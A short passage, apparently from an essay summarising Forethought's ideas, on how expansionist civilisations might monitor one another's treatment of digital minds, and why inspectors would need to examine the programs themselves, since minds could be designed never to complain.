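Other expansionists could take over the monitoring if they disliked suffering or distrusted their neighbours. But they might lose interest, and neighbours who all wanted to save resources could agree to stop monitoring each other. Inspectors could not rely on complaints from the minds that the safeguards protect. Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain, so inspectors would have to examine the programs themselves.
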